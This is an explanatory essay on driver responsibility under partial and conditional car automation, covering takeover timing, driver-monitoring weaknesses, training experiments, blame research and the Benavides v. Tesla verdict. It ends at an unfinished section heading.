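Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, issues a takeover request when it is ten seconds, or 361 metres, from a stopped van. It keeps its speed until the driver acts. Banks and colleagues give a range of 1.2 to 15 seconds for emergency responses under partial automation, and the two ends of that range can represent a fast and a slow driver.

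| Takeover | Time | Distance travelled | Distance left to the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.2 s | 43 m | 318 m |
| Average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 s | 98 m | 263 m |
| Slow | 15 s | 542 m | None; the car would have hit the van 5 seconds earlier |

The car also needs room to stop. If it brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which is 36.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 93 metres. That leaves 268 metres for the takeover, which the car covers in 7.4 seconds. An average driver could stop with plenty of room, but a driver who took eight seconds to take over would hit the van while still braking.

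Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people to brake, though perhaps not to understand the traffic well enough to change lanes safely. A more cautious design would slow the car as soon as it issued the takeover request, giving the driver more time and making any collision less severe.

### Drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle

The distance calculation assumes that drivers act once they see the danger. Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars found that some do not. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and Pipkorn and colleagues later described two of these, involving 76 of the drivers, in more detail. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped simulate automation that appeared highly reliable.

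After half an hour, the car in front suddenly changed lane, revealing either a bag of rubbish or a stationary balloon car about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The obstacle had been visible for a few seconds shortly before, until the car in front hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

The researchers had told all the participants to supervise continuously and intervene when needed. Sixteen received written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training that included objects in the lane as an example. Participants who looked away too long or too often received reminders. The reminders kept most drivers looking at the road, yet 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

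Afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All of them reported high trust that it would handle the situation. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that looking at the threat is not enough.

The answers about trust need some caution, because the researchers asked after the event, and someone who has just hit a bag has a motive to say that the car should have stopped. Most of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had also expected the car to act or been unsure. The groups differed more clearly in whether they realised in time that they had to act themselves. In a further analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour, so calling them fully attentive fits their last few seconds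 better than the whole drive.

Being on a test track may also have made participants more trusting, since they could reasonably assume that the researchers would not let them come to harm. But months of faultless driving might make a car's owner even more trusting.

The same three seconds would give a driver much less chance of stopping on a motorway. At 130 km/h, the obstacle would appear 108 metres ahead. The car would travel 81 metres in 2.25 seconds, Zhang and colleagues' average takeover time for urgent situations. Even braking hard over the remaining 27 metres, the driver would hit the obstacle at about 110 km/h unless they steered around it.

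### What driver monitoring detects

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. A sensor in the steering column can detect whether someone is applying a turning force to the wheel, but it may miss a hand that rests there without pushing, and it can't detect where the driver is looking. A camera can estimate the direction of the eyes and head if it has a clear view of the face. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, rates these safeguards. Its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol* includes tests of eye, head and hand tracking and of how alerts escalate, as well as tests in which something blocks the camera or hides the driver.

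IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies on public roads, each a month long. In one, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla whose Autopilot relied entirely on the steering-wheel sensor to monitor the driver. They drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended with the system locking the driver out, and one person accounted for twelve of the lockouts.

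The alerts changed drivers' behaviour, but not quite as intended. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26 per cent more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64 per cent, because drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Around the time of the alerts, they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A carmaker that looked only at escalations could wrongly conclude that drivers were becoming more careful.

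The other study followed 29 people in Volvos with the Pilot Assist system. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which included only people who drove a lot on motorways, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the beginning. That group had updated attention reminders, but the groups differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the reminders helped.

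Cameras prevent some of this, but how well they work depends on what the software counts as attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes that happened in early 2024 and involved Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), explains that a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze and that the system issued an alert after the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but that a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

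In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at almost 75 miles an hour hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. During the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, and looked back at the road for at most 0.4 seconds each time. The driver watched the road for one second in total, and never for long enough to recognise the danger. The system monitoring the driver rated them as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. The driver could not rely on the car to slow down either. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 miles an hour, because false alarms could cause sudden braking.

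After the crash in Philadelphia, which killed two people, NTSB found another weakness in the system, which could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in their view of the road. It asked Ford to make the system add up short distractions over a longer period and recognise objects in the driver's line of sight. It also urged US regulators to set performance requirements for driver monitoring, which they had not done.

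Ford could correct both faults with better software, but that wouldn't solve the problem Victor and colleagues found. Even a perfect gaze camera would have rated the 21 drivers attentive just before they crashed, because they were looking at the obstacle and a camera can't detect that a driver is waiting for the car to brake.

Designers have tried to keep drivers involved rather than only monitoring them. In a simulator study of 41 drivers, Lu tested a system that asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before they reached a pedestrian crossing, and issued a takeover request only if someone was crossing. Drivers performed better than with the takeover request alone, and reported less workload and more trust. But the car has to identify in advance where trouble is likely, so this would not help with a failure that nobody foresaw.

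Another approach is to let drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This fits the faster reactions under shared steering in George and colleagues' simulator, but it is based on owners' statements rather than their observed driving.

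### Chosen distraction and ordinary lapses

Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey that ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-vehicle features as greater dangers on the road than mechanical problems. Drivers can also stop paying attention without choosing to, though "misuse" suggests a choice. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* distinguishes drivers who lose awareness because they are doing something else, such as using the entertainment system, from those whose minds wander because the task is monotonous.

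The Philadelphia driver is at one end of the range because she could have avoided everything she did wrong. NTSB found that she was impaired by alcohol, was probably using her phone, and was driving about 27 miles an hour over the limit through roadworks. Experiments on vigilance don't excuse any of this. NTSB also found that Ford contributed to the crash by letting the system run at that speed. Ford is accountable for that, but it doesn't make the driver less culpable.

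The Volvo participants who hit the obstacle are near the other end. They were looking where they should but did not grasp that the car would not act. Most participants avoided the obstacle, so the lapse was not inevitable. But if more than a quarter of instructed drivers make the same mistake within half an hour, the mistake is weak evidence that a particular driver was careless. A carmaker that sells thousands of such cars can predict that some drivers will make it, even though each driver may expect not to.

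The San Antonio driver is harder to judge. The driver chose to look at the screen, and few people would excuse someone who watched the road for one second in five while steering by hand. But the screen would have been showing directions to a charging station, each glance was short, and the system meant to detect distraction gave no alert in those last seconds. The driver seems to deserve some blame, but less than someone who ignored repeated warnings or learned to defeat them.

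Investigators often lack the evidence to distinguish these cases. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps. The apps showed phone use in the 30 seconds before 7 per cent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 per cent of two-vehicle crashes, but police had recorded it in fewer than 1 per cent. The figures cover driving in general and include phones that were only showing a map. Even so, investigators probably mistake many drivers who chose to use a phone for drivers who had a momentary lapse.

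Investigators can also wrongly conclude from a crash that the driver was not watching the road. After the fatal Tesla crash in 2016, according to Banks and colleagues, the US road safety regulator named human error as the main cause and speculated that the driver had been distracted for an extended period. The driver may well have been, since the car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. But failing to brake does not prove that a driver was distracted, because drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle that they were looking at.

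## What drivers and operators know and what training changes

Nearly all the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had expected the car to act. That expectation was part of their mental model, their beliefs about what the car could do and when. Drivers rely on such a model because they cannot consult a manual while driving. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, cite Donald Norman's warning that people who do not get a good mental model from designers or trainers will create their own, which may be wrong.

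Drivers can make three especially important errors. They can be wrong about which mode the system is in, for example by thinking that it is steering when it has switched off. They can overestimate the range of situations it can handle, as the driver in the van case may have done. They can also be wrong about who is driving, and so about whose job it is to watch the road. Someone could know every technical limit of a Level 2 system and still assume that the car will prompt them to take over when it reaches one.

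Differences between cars make mode errors more likely. According to IIHS, Tesla's Autopilot stops keeping the car in its lane when the driver steers, whereas Ford's BlueCruise stays on during small adjustments. A Ford owner who rents a Tesla might steer around a pothole, let go of the wheel and assume the car is still steering.

Even specialists can be unclear about who is driving. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop where 11 experts from research, industry and government agreed that drivers misunderstand their role, overrate their cars and sometimes don't know which mode is on. But the paper describes a Level 3 car as driving under human supervision, although SAE International does not expect a Level 3 user to supervise.

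### Names, advertising and manuals

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes a survey in which researchers asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five partial automation systems, without saying which company made each one. InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent for "ProPilot Assist" and 27 per cent for "Super Cruise". More drivers therefore thought hands-free driving was safe with Autopilot, which requires hands on the wheel, than with Super Cruise, which allows it under certain conditions.

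*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) reports an on-road experiment in which the way a system was described affected participants' behaviour as well as their beliefs. Researchers introduced 90 people to the same Cadillac with its badges covered. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

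Almost everyone in both groups understood that they had to pay attention. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could avoid vehicles beside it, even though the materials said it could not. These participants spent more of a 31-mile drive with their hands and feet away from the controls, and were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. Because the groups differed in both the name and the emphasis, the experiment cannot show how much the name alone mattered.

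Owners' beliefs also depend on experience. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53 per cent of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" had misled relatively few people in the earlier survey, so the high figure among its users probably has more to do with months of hands-free driving, or with who buys such cars, than with the name. Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports that the survey covered 600 users. About 40 per cent of those with Autopilot or Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and refused to restart, though this had evidently not persuaded all of them that they were supervising.

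There is less evidence about advertising. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (2024) reports on a workshop of 21 specialists, who observed that advertisers aim to influence what people buy rather than how they drive. An accurate advertisement can still mislead someone who does not know the system's limits. However, the specialists listed how advertisements affect understanding as a question for research.

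Owner's manuals do not reliably correct these beliefs. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed manuals from 12 carmakers and found different names for similar features, different operating speeds and limited guidance on when the systems might fail. Dealers have little time to fill the gaps. The paper cites a 2015 report that the handover of a new car takes about 30 minutes, and it found that dealers did not consistently use that time to explain automation. People who buy the car second-hand, rent it or borrow it from a relative may not get a handover at all.

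### Whether a click can transfer responsibility

A carmaker could list an automated driving system's limits and the driver's duties on a screen, and keep the system off until the driver presses "I agree". Pattinson, Chen and Basu (2020), in *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, ask whether this would shift legal responsibility to the driver. Under a common-law doctrine in the UK, someone who knowingly accepts a risk cannot claim compensation for the resulting harm. But the person must have understood the risk beforehand, and the doctrine does not protect a manufacturer whose product was defective.

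Pattinson and colleagues doubt that a click would meet this standard. People often accept online terms without understanding them, and some ignore even the safety videos on aircraft. If carmakers know that drivers are unlikely to absorb what is on the screen, that may itself weaken the consent. The argument is theoretical, and Pattinson and colleagues accept that nobody knows how courts would treat such agreements. It is persuasive about blame, however, because a driver learns no more from clicking than from signing the carmaker's terms and conditions. Even valid consent would affect only the driver's own claim, not that of the injured van driver, who never agreed to anything.

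A warning screen can still tell drivers in advance that they may have to explain a crash. The European expert group considered such notice necessary for fair accountability. To find out whether drivers understand the system, the carmaker would have to question them, for example by asking whether the car will brake for a stationary vehicle. The specialists at the AAA Foundation's workshop suggested studying systems that unlock new features as drivers complete stages of training.

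Pressing a button to accept control during the journey is also weak evidence that a driver is ready, because drivers may misjudge their own readiness, as Pattinson and colleagues point out.

### The CHAT experiment

Shaw and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested whether a short lesson could prepare people better than a manual. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, funded the work. The lesson taught a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, take over". After a takeover request, drivers first check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spots and any hazards. They then assess their position, the road and what they need to do next, and finally take the controls. The researchers hoped the routine would become as automatic as the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that British learners memorise.

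They analysed data from 24 people in a driving simulator. Eleven spent 15 minutes on narrated slides about Level 3 cars, the driver's role and CHAT. The other 13 spent the same time reading a manual modelled on Tesla's. After a practice drive, everyone used the automation for about ten minutes on a dual carriageway, and could use their own phones, laptops or books. The car then gave them 60 seconds' notice to prepare to drive. At the same moment, another car began to follow closely, where the drivers could see it in their mirrors.

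| Average result | CHAT lesson | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the notice and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time until they finished with their other activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |

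The lesson did not measurably improve how people handled the car. In the ten seconds after the takeover, the groups did not differ significantly in how steadily they kept their lane, how often they corrected the steering or how close they came to other vehicles. Shaw and colleagues point out that the lesson taught no handling skills and that participants could complete the manoeuvre safely in different ways. The lesson does seem to have prevented a rise in trust. After the drive, people who had read the manual trusted the automation more than before, while the CHAT group's trust did not change.

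The results show that people will follow a routine they learned a few minutes earlier, but are weaker evidence that people drove more safely. The slides told participants to check their mirrors, and most of the improvements were in mirror checks or in noticing something visible in the mirrors. Five people in the CHAT group were not doing anything else when the notice came, compared with three in the larger manual group, which may partly explain why the CHAT group responded faster. Participants also had a generous sixty seconds of warning, so the experiment does not show whether people could complete the routine with only ten.

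The slides also told participants that they were responsible for the vehicle's actions throughout the journey and had to stay aware of their surroundings, which is more than SAE International asks of a Level 3 user. The extra mirror checks may be a sensible precaution, but it would be unfair to blame a Level 3 user for omitting them while the system was driving.

### Practice, responsibility and knowledge

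Training may improve handling more if people practise takeovers. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided 48 new drivers in China into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to use the system. The second also had lessons on the system's limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then practised takeovers four times with feedback. In the simulator, participants did mental tasks on a screen until a takeover request came 6 or 10 seconds before roadworks or fog.

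Both groups that had the extra lessons took over more than 0.8 seconds sooner than the first group. At the road's limit of 120 km/h, a car covers about 27 metres in that time. Adding practice to the lessons did not make people any faster. But the group that practised kept an average of 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the first group, and found the takeovers less demanding. These drivers also completed fewer of the sums they could do at their own pace. This may be safer, but it reduces the free time that makes a Level 3 car attractive.

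The effect of training also depends on what it emphasises. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared lessons about the driver's responsibility, lessons about the system's limits and no training. When nothing on the road suggested trouble, the responsibility group took fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than the other two groups. The group taught about limits took over more slowly than the untrained group. One possible explanation is that a list of limits encourages drivers to look for the listed problems and relax when they see none, whereas an instruction to keep watching applies even when the driver cannot name the danger.

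*Effects of Training Content and Approach* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 60 people, that varied the content of the training, whether it took place on video or in a car, and whether participants practised or just watched. Every version generally improved knowledge, and training in a car improved it more than video did. But no version led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably. Everyone had some training before the simulator drive, so the experiments compare types of training and cannot show how untrained people would have done.

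### Whether the effects last

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested 36 middle-aged and older drivers before training, straight after it and again within a week. Twelve read manuals, 12 studied a short illustrated lesson on a tablet, and 12 practised in a simulator. The lesson and the simulator covered eight situations in which the systems might fail, including a stationary vehicle ahead. The manual group's average multiple-choice score rose by 49 percentage points straight after training and was still 46 points above its starting level at the second visit. The tablet group initially improved by 18 points more than the manual group, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant at the second visit.

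The questions at that visit tested more than memory, because participants answered them just after driving a car with these systems for about 37 minutes, with a researcher beside them to help. The tablet group switched the systems on about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but using a system more often is not necessarily safer.

Longer experience may undo some of what people learn. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite research in which drivers tended to forget limitations they never encountered. They could easily forget that a system fails to detect stationary vehicles, since they may drive for months without meeting one in their lane. Shaw and colleagues describe an earlier week-long simulator study in which drivers became better at controlling the car after a takeover. But each day they also spent longer on their own activities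 after the car had asked them to prepare to take over.

None of these experiments tested whether training still works after a software update. An update can make a driver's correct belief false, for example if the car begins to brake for stationary vehicles at some speeds but not others. A feature can also disappear when a subscription lapses. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's workshop listed updates and the durability of mental models among the topics needing research. A general routine such as CHAT, or an instruction to keep watching, should survive an update better than a list of limitations. Even this calls for some caution, because DeGuzman and Donmez found additional benefits for events that their training had covered.

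### Instruction, testing and licences

Private drivers usually need only an ordinary licence. In the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), Shaw said that driver training was the same for automated vehicles as for manual ones. According to Wang and colleagues, there are still no widely agreed standards for training users. However, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends adding automation to driver education, and the UK's transport department has suggested demonstrations at the point of sale and in-car training modules.

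Authorities can ask more of employees. Under California's 2018 testing regulations, safety drivers had to complete a company training programme that included behind-the-wheel instruction on the system's limits and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Companies also had to train the remote operators of driverless test vehicles and certify that they held the right class of licence. The companies designed these courses and gave the state an outline. The regulations set no schedule for refresher training. An employer can keep someone off the next shift until they have learned about an update. A carmaker can't keep a customer from driving, though it could keep the updated feature switched off until the customer has learned about it.

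*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* describes a workshop whose participants considered existing driving tests outdated. They proposed assessing drivers continually, with regular checks that change as the software does, short training modules like those in other professions, and more use of simulators. Shaw and colleagues suggest teaching CHAT to learners, or to experienced drivers when they buy or rent a Level 3 car. Changing only the test for new drivers would do little for the roughly 40 million people who already hold a British licence. Participants in the AAA Foundation's workshop raised the idea of cheaper insurance for drivers who become certified on their own cars, which could reach some existing drivers without a change in the law.

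A written test would be the cheapest reform, but it would measure the same knowledge that Zhang, Kim and Brennan improved without clearly improving decisions. A simulator test with an unexpected failure would be more informative, but candidates would know they were being tested, and few examiners could make the test an hour long to let boredom set in.

Training cannot stop attention from fading over a long, uneventful drive, and classroom lessons did not prevent crashes on Volvo's test track. If a carmaker has trained a customer well, the customer can less easily claim not to have known the system's limits. But the training does not make it fair to blame the customer for a lapse that ordinary trained drivers would also be likely to make.

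## Who gets blamed, who pays and the incentives this creates

Drivers are still often blamed for such lapses. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares their position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having had little control over it. Unlike the car part, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by exposing the human to blame, and it draws attention away from the people who designed and managed the system. Nobody needs to plan this, because the system's design and the news coverage of an accident can be enough to cause it. A moral crumple zone is a role that makes scapegoating likely, rather than the act of scapegoating itself.

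### Operators who absorbed the blame

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Other valves, which someone had mistakenly left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply. Nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water and had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

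Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission criticised the control room and management's attitudes, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions in isolation. Managers had known about problems with the clogged equipment for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for overseers, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access because of decisions other people had made.

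Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, a faulty device, which the airline was already replacing on other aircraft, caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots then made a series of errors and the aircraft stalled. In Avery's account, both the public and the official report concentrated on the pilots and treated the mechanical fault largely as an afterthought. These pilots could still fly the aircraft, so they had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" might suggest. But the automation left them with a problem without warning, much as a car does to its driver in a silent failure.

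Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. They also do not show whether people are inclined to blame the human or were following what officials and journalists told them.

### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this with invented crashes. Each car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants read how the car killed a pedestrian, then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

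In some stories only the standby driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the main driver was on a safe course. Participants mostly blamed the standby driver, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene. In these stories, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants.

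The difference came from lower ratings for the machine side, which combined the car and its maker.

| Who was driving when the car hit the pedestrian | Machine's rating, first study | Machine's rating, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 68.0 (main and standby) | 75.6 (no standby) |
| Machine, with a human on standby | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine on standby | 53.4 | 48.5 |

The first study's comparison is a little unfair, because a machine in both roles made two mistakes, and it is reasonable to blame it more than a machine that made one. The second study avoids this problem, because the machine made one mistake whether or not it shared the car with a human. Even so, the fully automated car's rating was 16 points higher than that of a machine with a human on standby. The human's failure to correct the machine somehow made the machine's failure seem less serious.

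The size of the human's disadvantage varies a lot. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, it was under 4 points. It was about 11 points in a fourth study and under 3 points in a fifth, which had the largest sample, at 2,000 people. The human was at a disadvantage in all five, but the smallest difference is too small to suggest that the human nearly always takes most of the blame.

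Avery found a stronger effect when a machine hands control to a human at a bad moment. One experiment described a crash of a partly automated car, and another described a racially biased bail decision an official made with an algorithm's help. People eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the human who had received control, even when that person probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. Avery calls this "fumble bias", and it appeared whether participants were asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally, so they were not just blaming whoever had control last.

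One explanation is that people blame those who can understand right and wrong. In Avery's experiments, the more capable of moral judgement someone seemed, the more participants blamed them. This is a sensible reason to blame a driver more than software. But participants also blamed the driver more than the software's developers or the company, and moral capacity cannot justify that. A final study suggested that explaining to people the problems with handovers partly corrects the bias.

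Participants in both sets of experiments read short descriptions, whereas real jurors may spend weeks hearing experts and seeing a company's internal documents. News reports are probably closer to the descriptions used in the experiments. According to Awad and colleagues, a rumour spread after the fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it.

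Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient toward faulty machines if they set the safety standards for automated cars, and suggest that national rules may be needed instead. Such leniency could be unfair to drivers, and a company that expects the driver to be blamed also has less reason to improve the car.

### A model of who pays for safety

Economists study this effect by treating safety as something that people and companies buy. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser, in *When Engineering Meets Economics*, describe a carmaker that sets its prices and safety investment to minimise its production costs and expected crash losses. A regulator chooses the liability rule that minimises the total cost of precautions and crashes. A simpler version of this model includes only a driver and a carmaker.

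Suppose the driver spends x on care, counting time and effort as money, and the maker spends y. The probability of a crash, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and a crash causes a loss of L. The total cost to society is

x + y + p(x, y) × L.

A maker that bears only a share s of the losses tries to minimise

y + s × p(x, y) × L.

A party that pays a share s of total losses will stop adding safeguards when another dollar of spending reduces those losses by less than 1/s dollars. If its share is 33 per cent, it will reject any safeguard that saves less than about three dollars for each dollar it costs.

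In an invented example, a safeguard costs $300 per car and reduces expected crash losses by $500 over the car's life, a net gain to society of $200. A maker that bears all the losses fits the safeguard, but one that bears 33 per cent does not, because it would save only $165. A maker would have to bear at least 60 per cent of the losses to recover the safeguard's cost.

Customers could solve this problem, but only if they knew how likely a lapse was. The driver bears the other 67 per cent of the losses, or $335, and so would gain by paying an extra $300 for a car with the safeguard. But a driver who expects to stay alert will see no reason to pay.

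Making the driver bear more of the losses does not help much if the driver cannot become more attentive. Suppose the only effective remedy for a wandering mind is to stop for a rest every half hour, which would take $200 worth of the driver's time over the car's life and reduce expected losses by $50. Even a driver who bore every loss would not make those stops. Liability would still compensate the victim, but it would barely improve safety. It can do more to influence choices that drivers control, such as putting a phone out of reach or leaving the system off on an unsuitable road.

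The model leaves out several things that could make a maker more careful. A court can make a company pay more than the whole loss by adding punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others. Bad publicity can reduce sales, and a regulator can require a safeguard whatever the maker's share of the losses. The model also leaves out things that could make a maker less careful. Many injured people never sue, and some who do cannot prove the car was defective. Finally, the model assumes both sides know the odds, which is doubtful for drivers and for makers of new systems.

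### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide the losses from a crash between the driver and the carmaker, Tesla. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

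The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot switched off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, too late for McGee to stop.

McGee was not a moral crumple zone. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash and that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that watching the road was his job. But he believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. That mistake may explain why he thought he could reach for the phone, but it hardly excuses him.

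The case against Tesla concerned what it could have done earlier. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and resuming Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have led to another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to the system. According to its manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee was able to use it on a country road. After the 2016 crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not replied.

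The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three safeguards, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in support of Tesla's appeal:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla (2025) maintained that the car was not defective, that the company had provided extensive warnings and that McGee alone caused the injuries.

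The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it, and that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. This weakens the argument for restricting the roads where Autopilot works. The argument about McGee's record of inattention seems stronger, because Tesla had evidence about this particular driver. One expert, Mary Cummings, thought the changes Tesla made in a 2023 recall would probably have led to McGee being suspended from Autopilot that day. He could still have dropped his phone, but he would have been steering by hand and might have been less willing to look away for so long.

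In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom allowed claims against Tesla for defective design and inadequate warnings to go to trial. She dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. So under Florida law, people injured by a misled driver cannot sue for negligent misrepresentation, even if the company's statements contributed to the crash.

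In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Compensation totalled about $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of this was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, which Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides into $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs (WYSU, 2025), and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement (Electrek, 2026).

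The jury assigned the human twice as much responsibility as the machine, which resembles the experimental results. But this is weak evidence of bias, because McGee behaved much worse than the human drivers in the invented crashes, who only failed to swerve. The punitive damages also show that jurors can be severe with a company once they have seen detailed evidence about it.

### What the appeal could change

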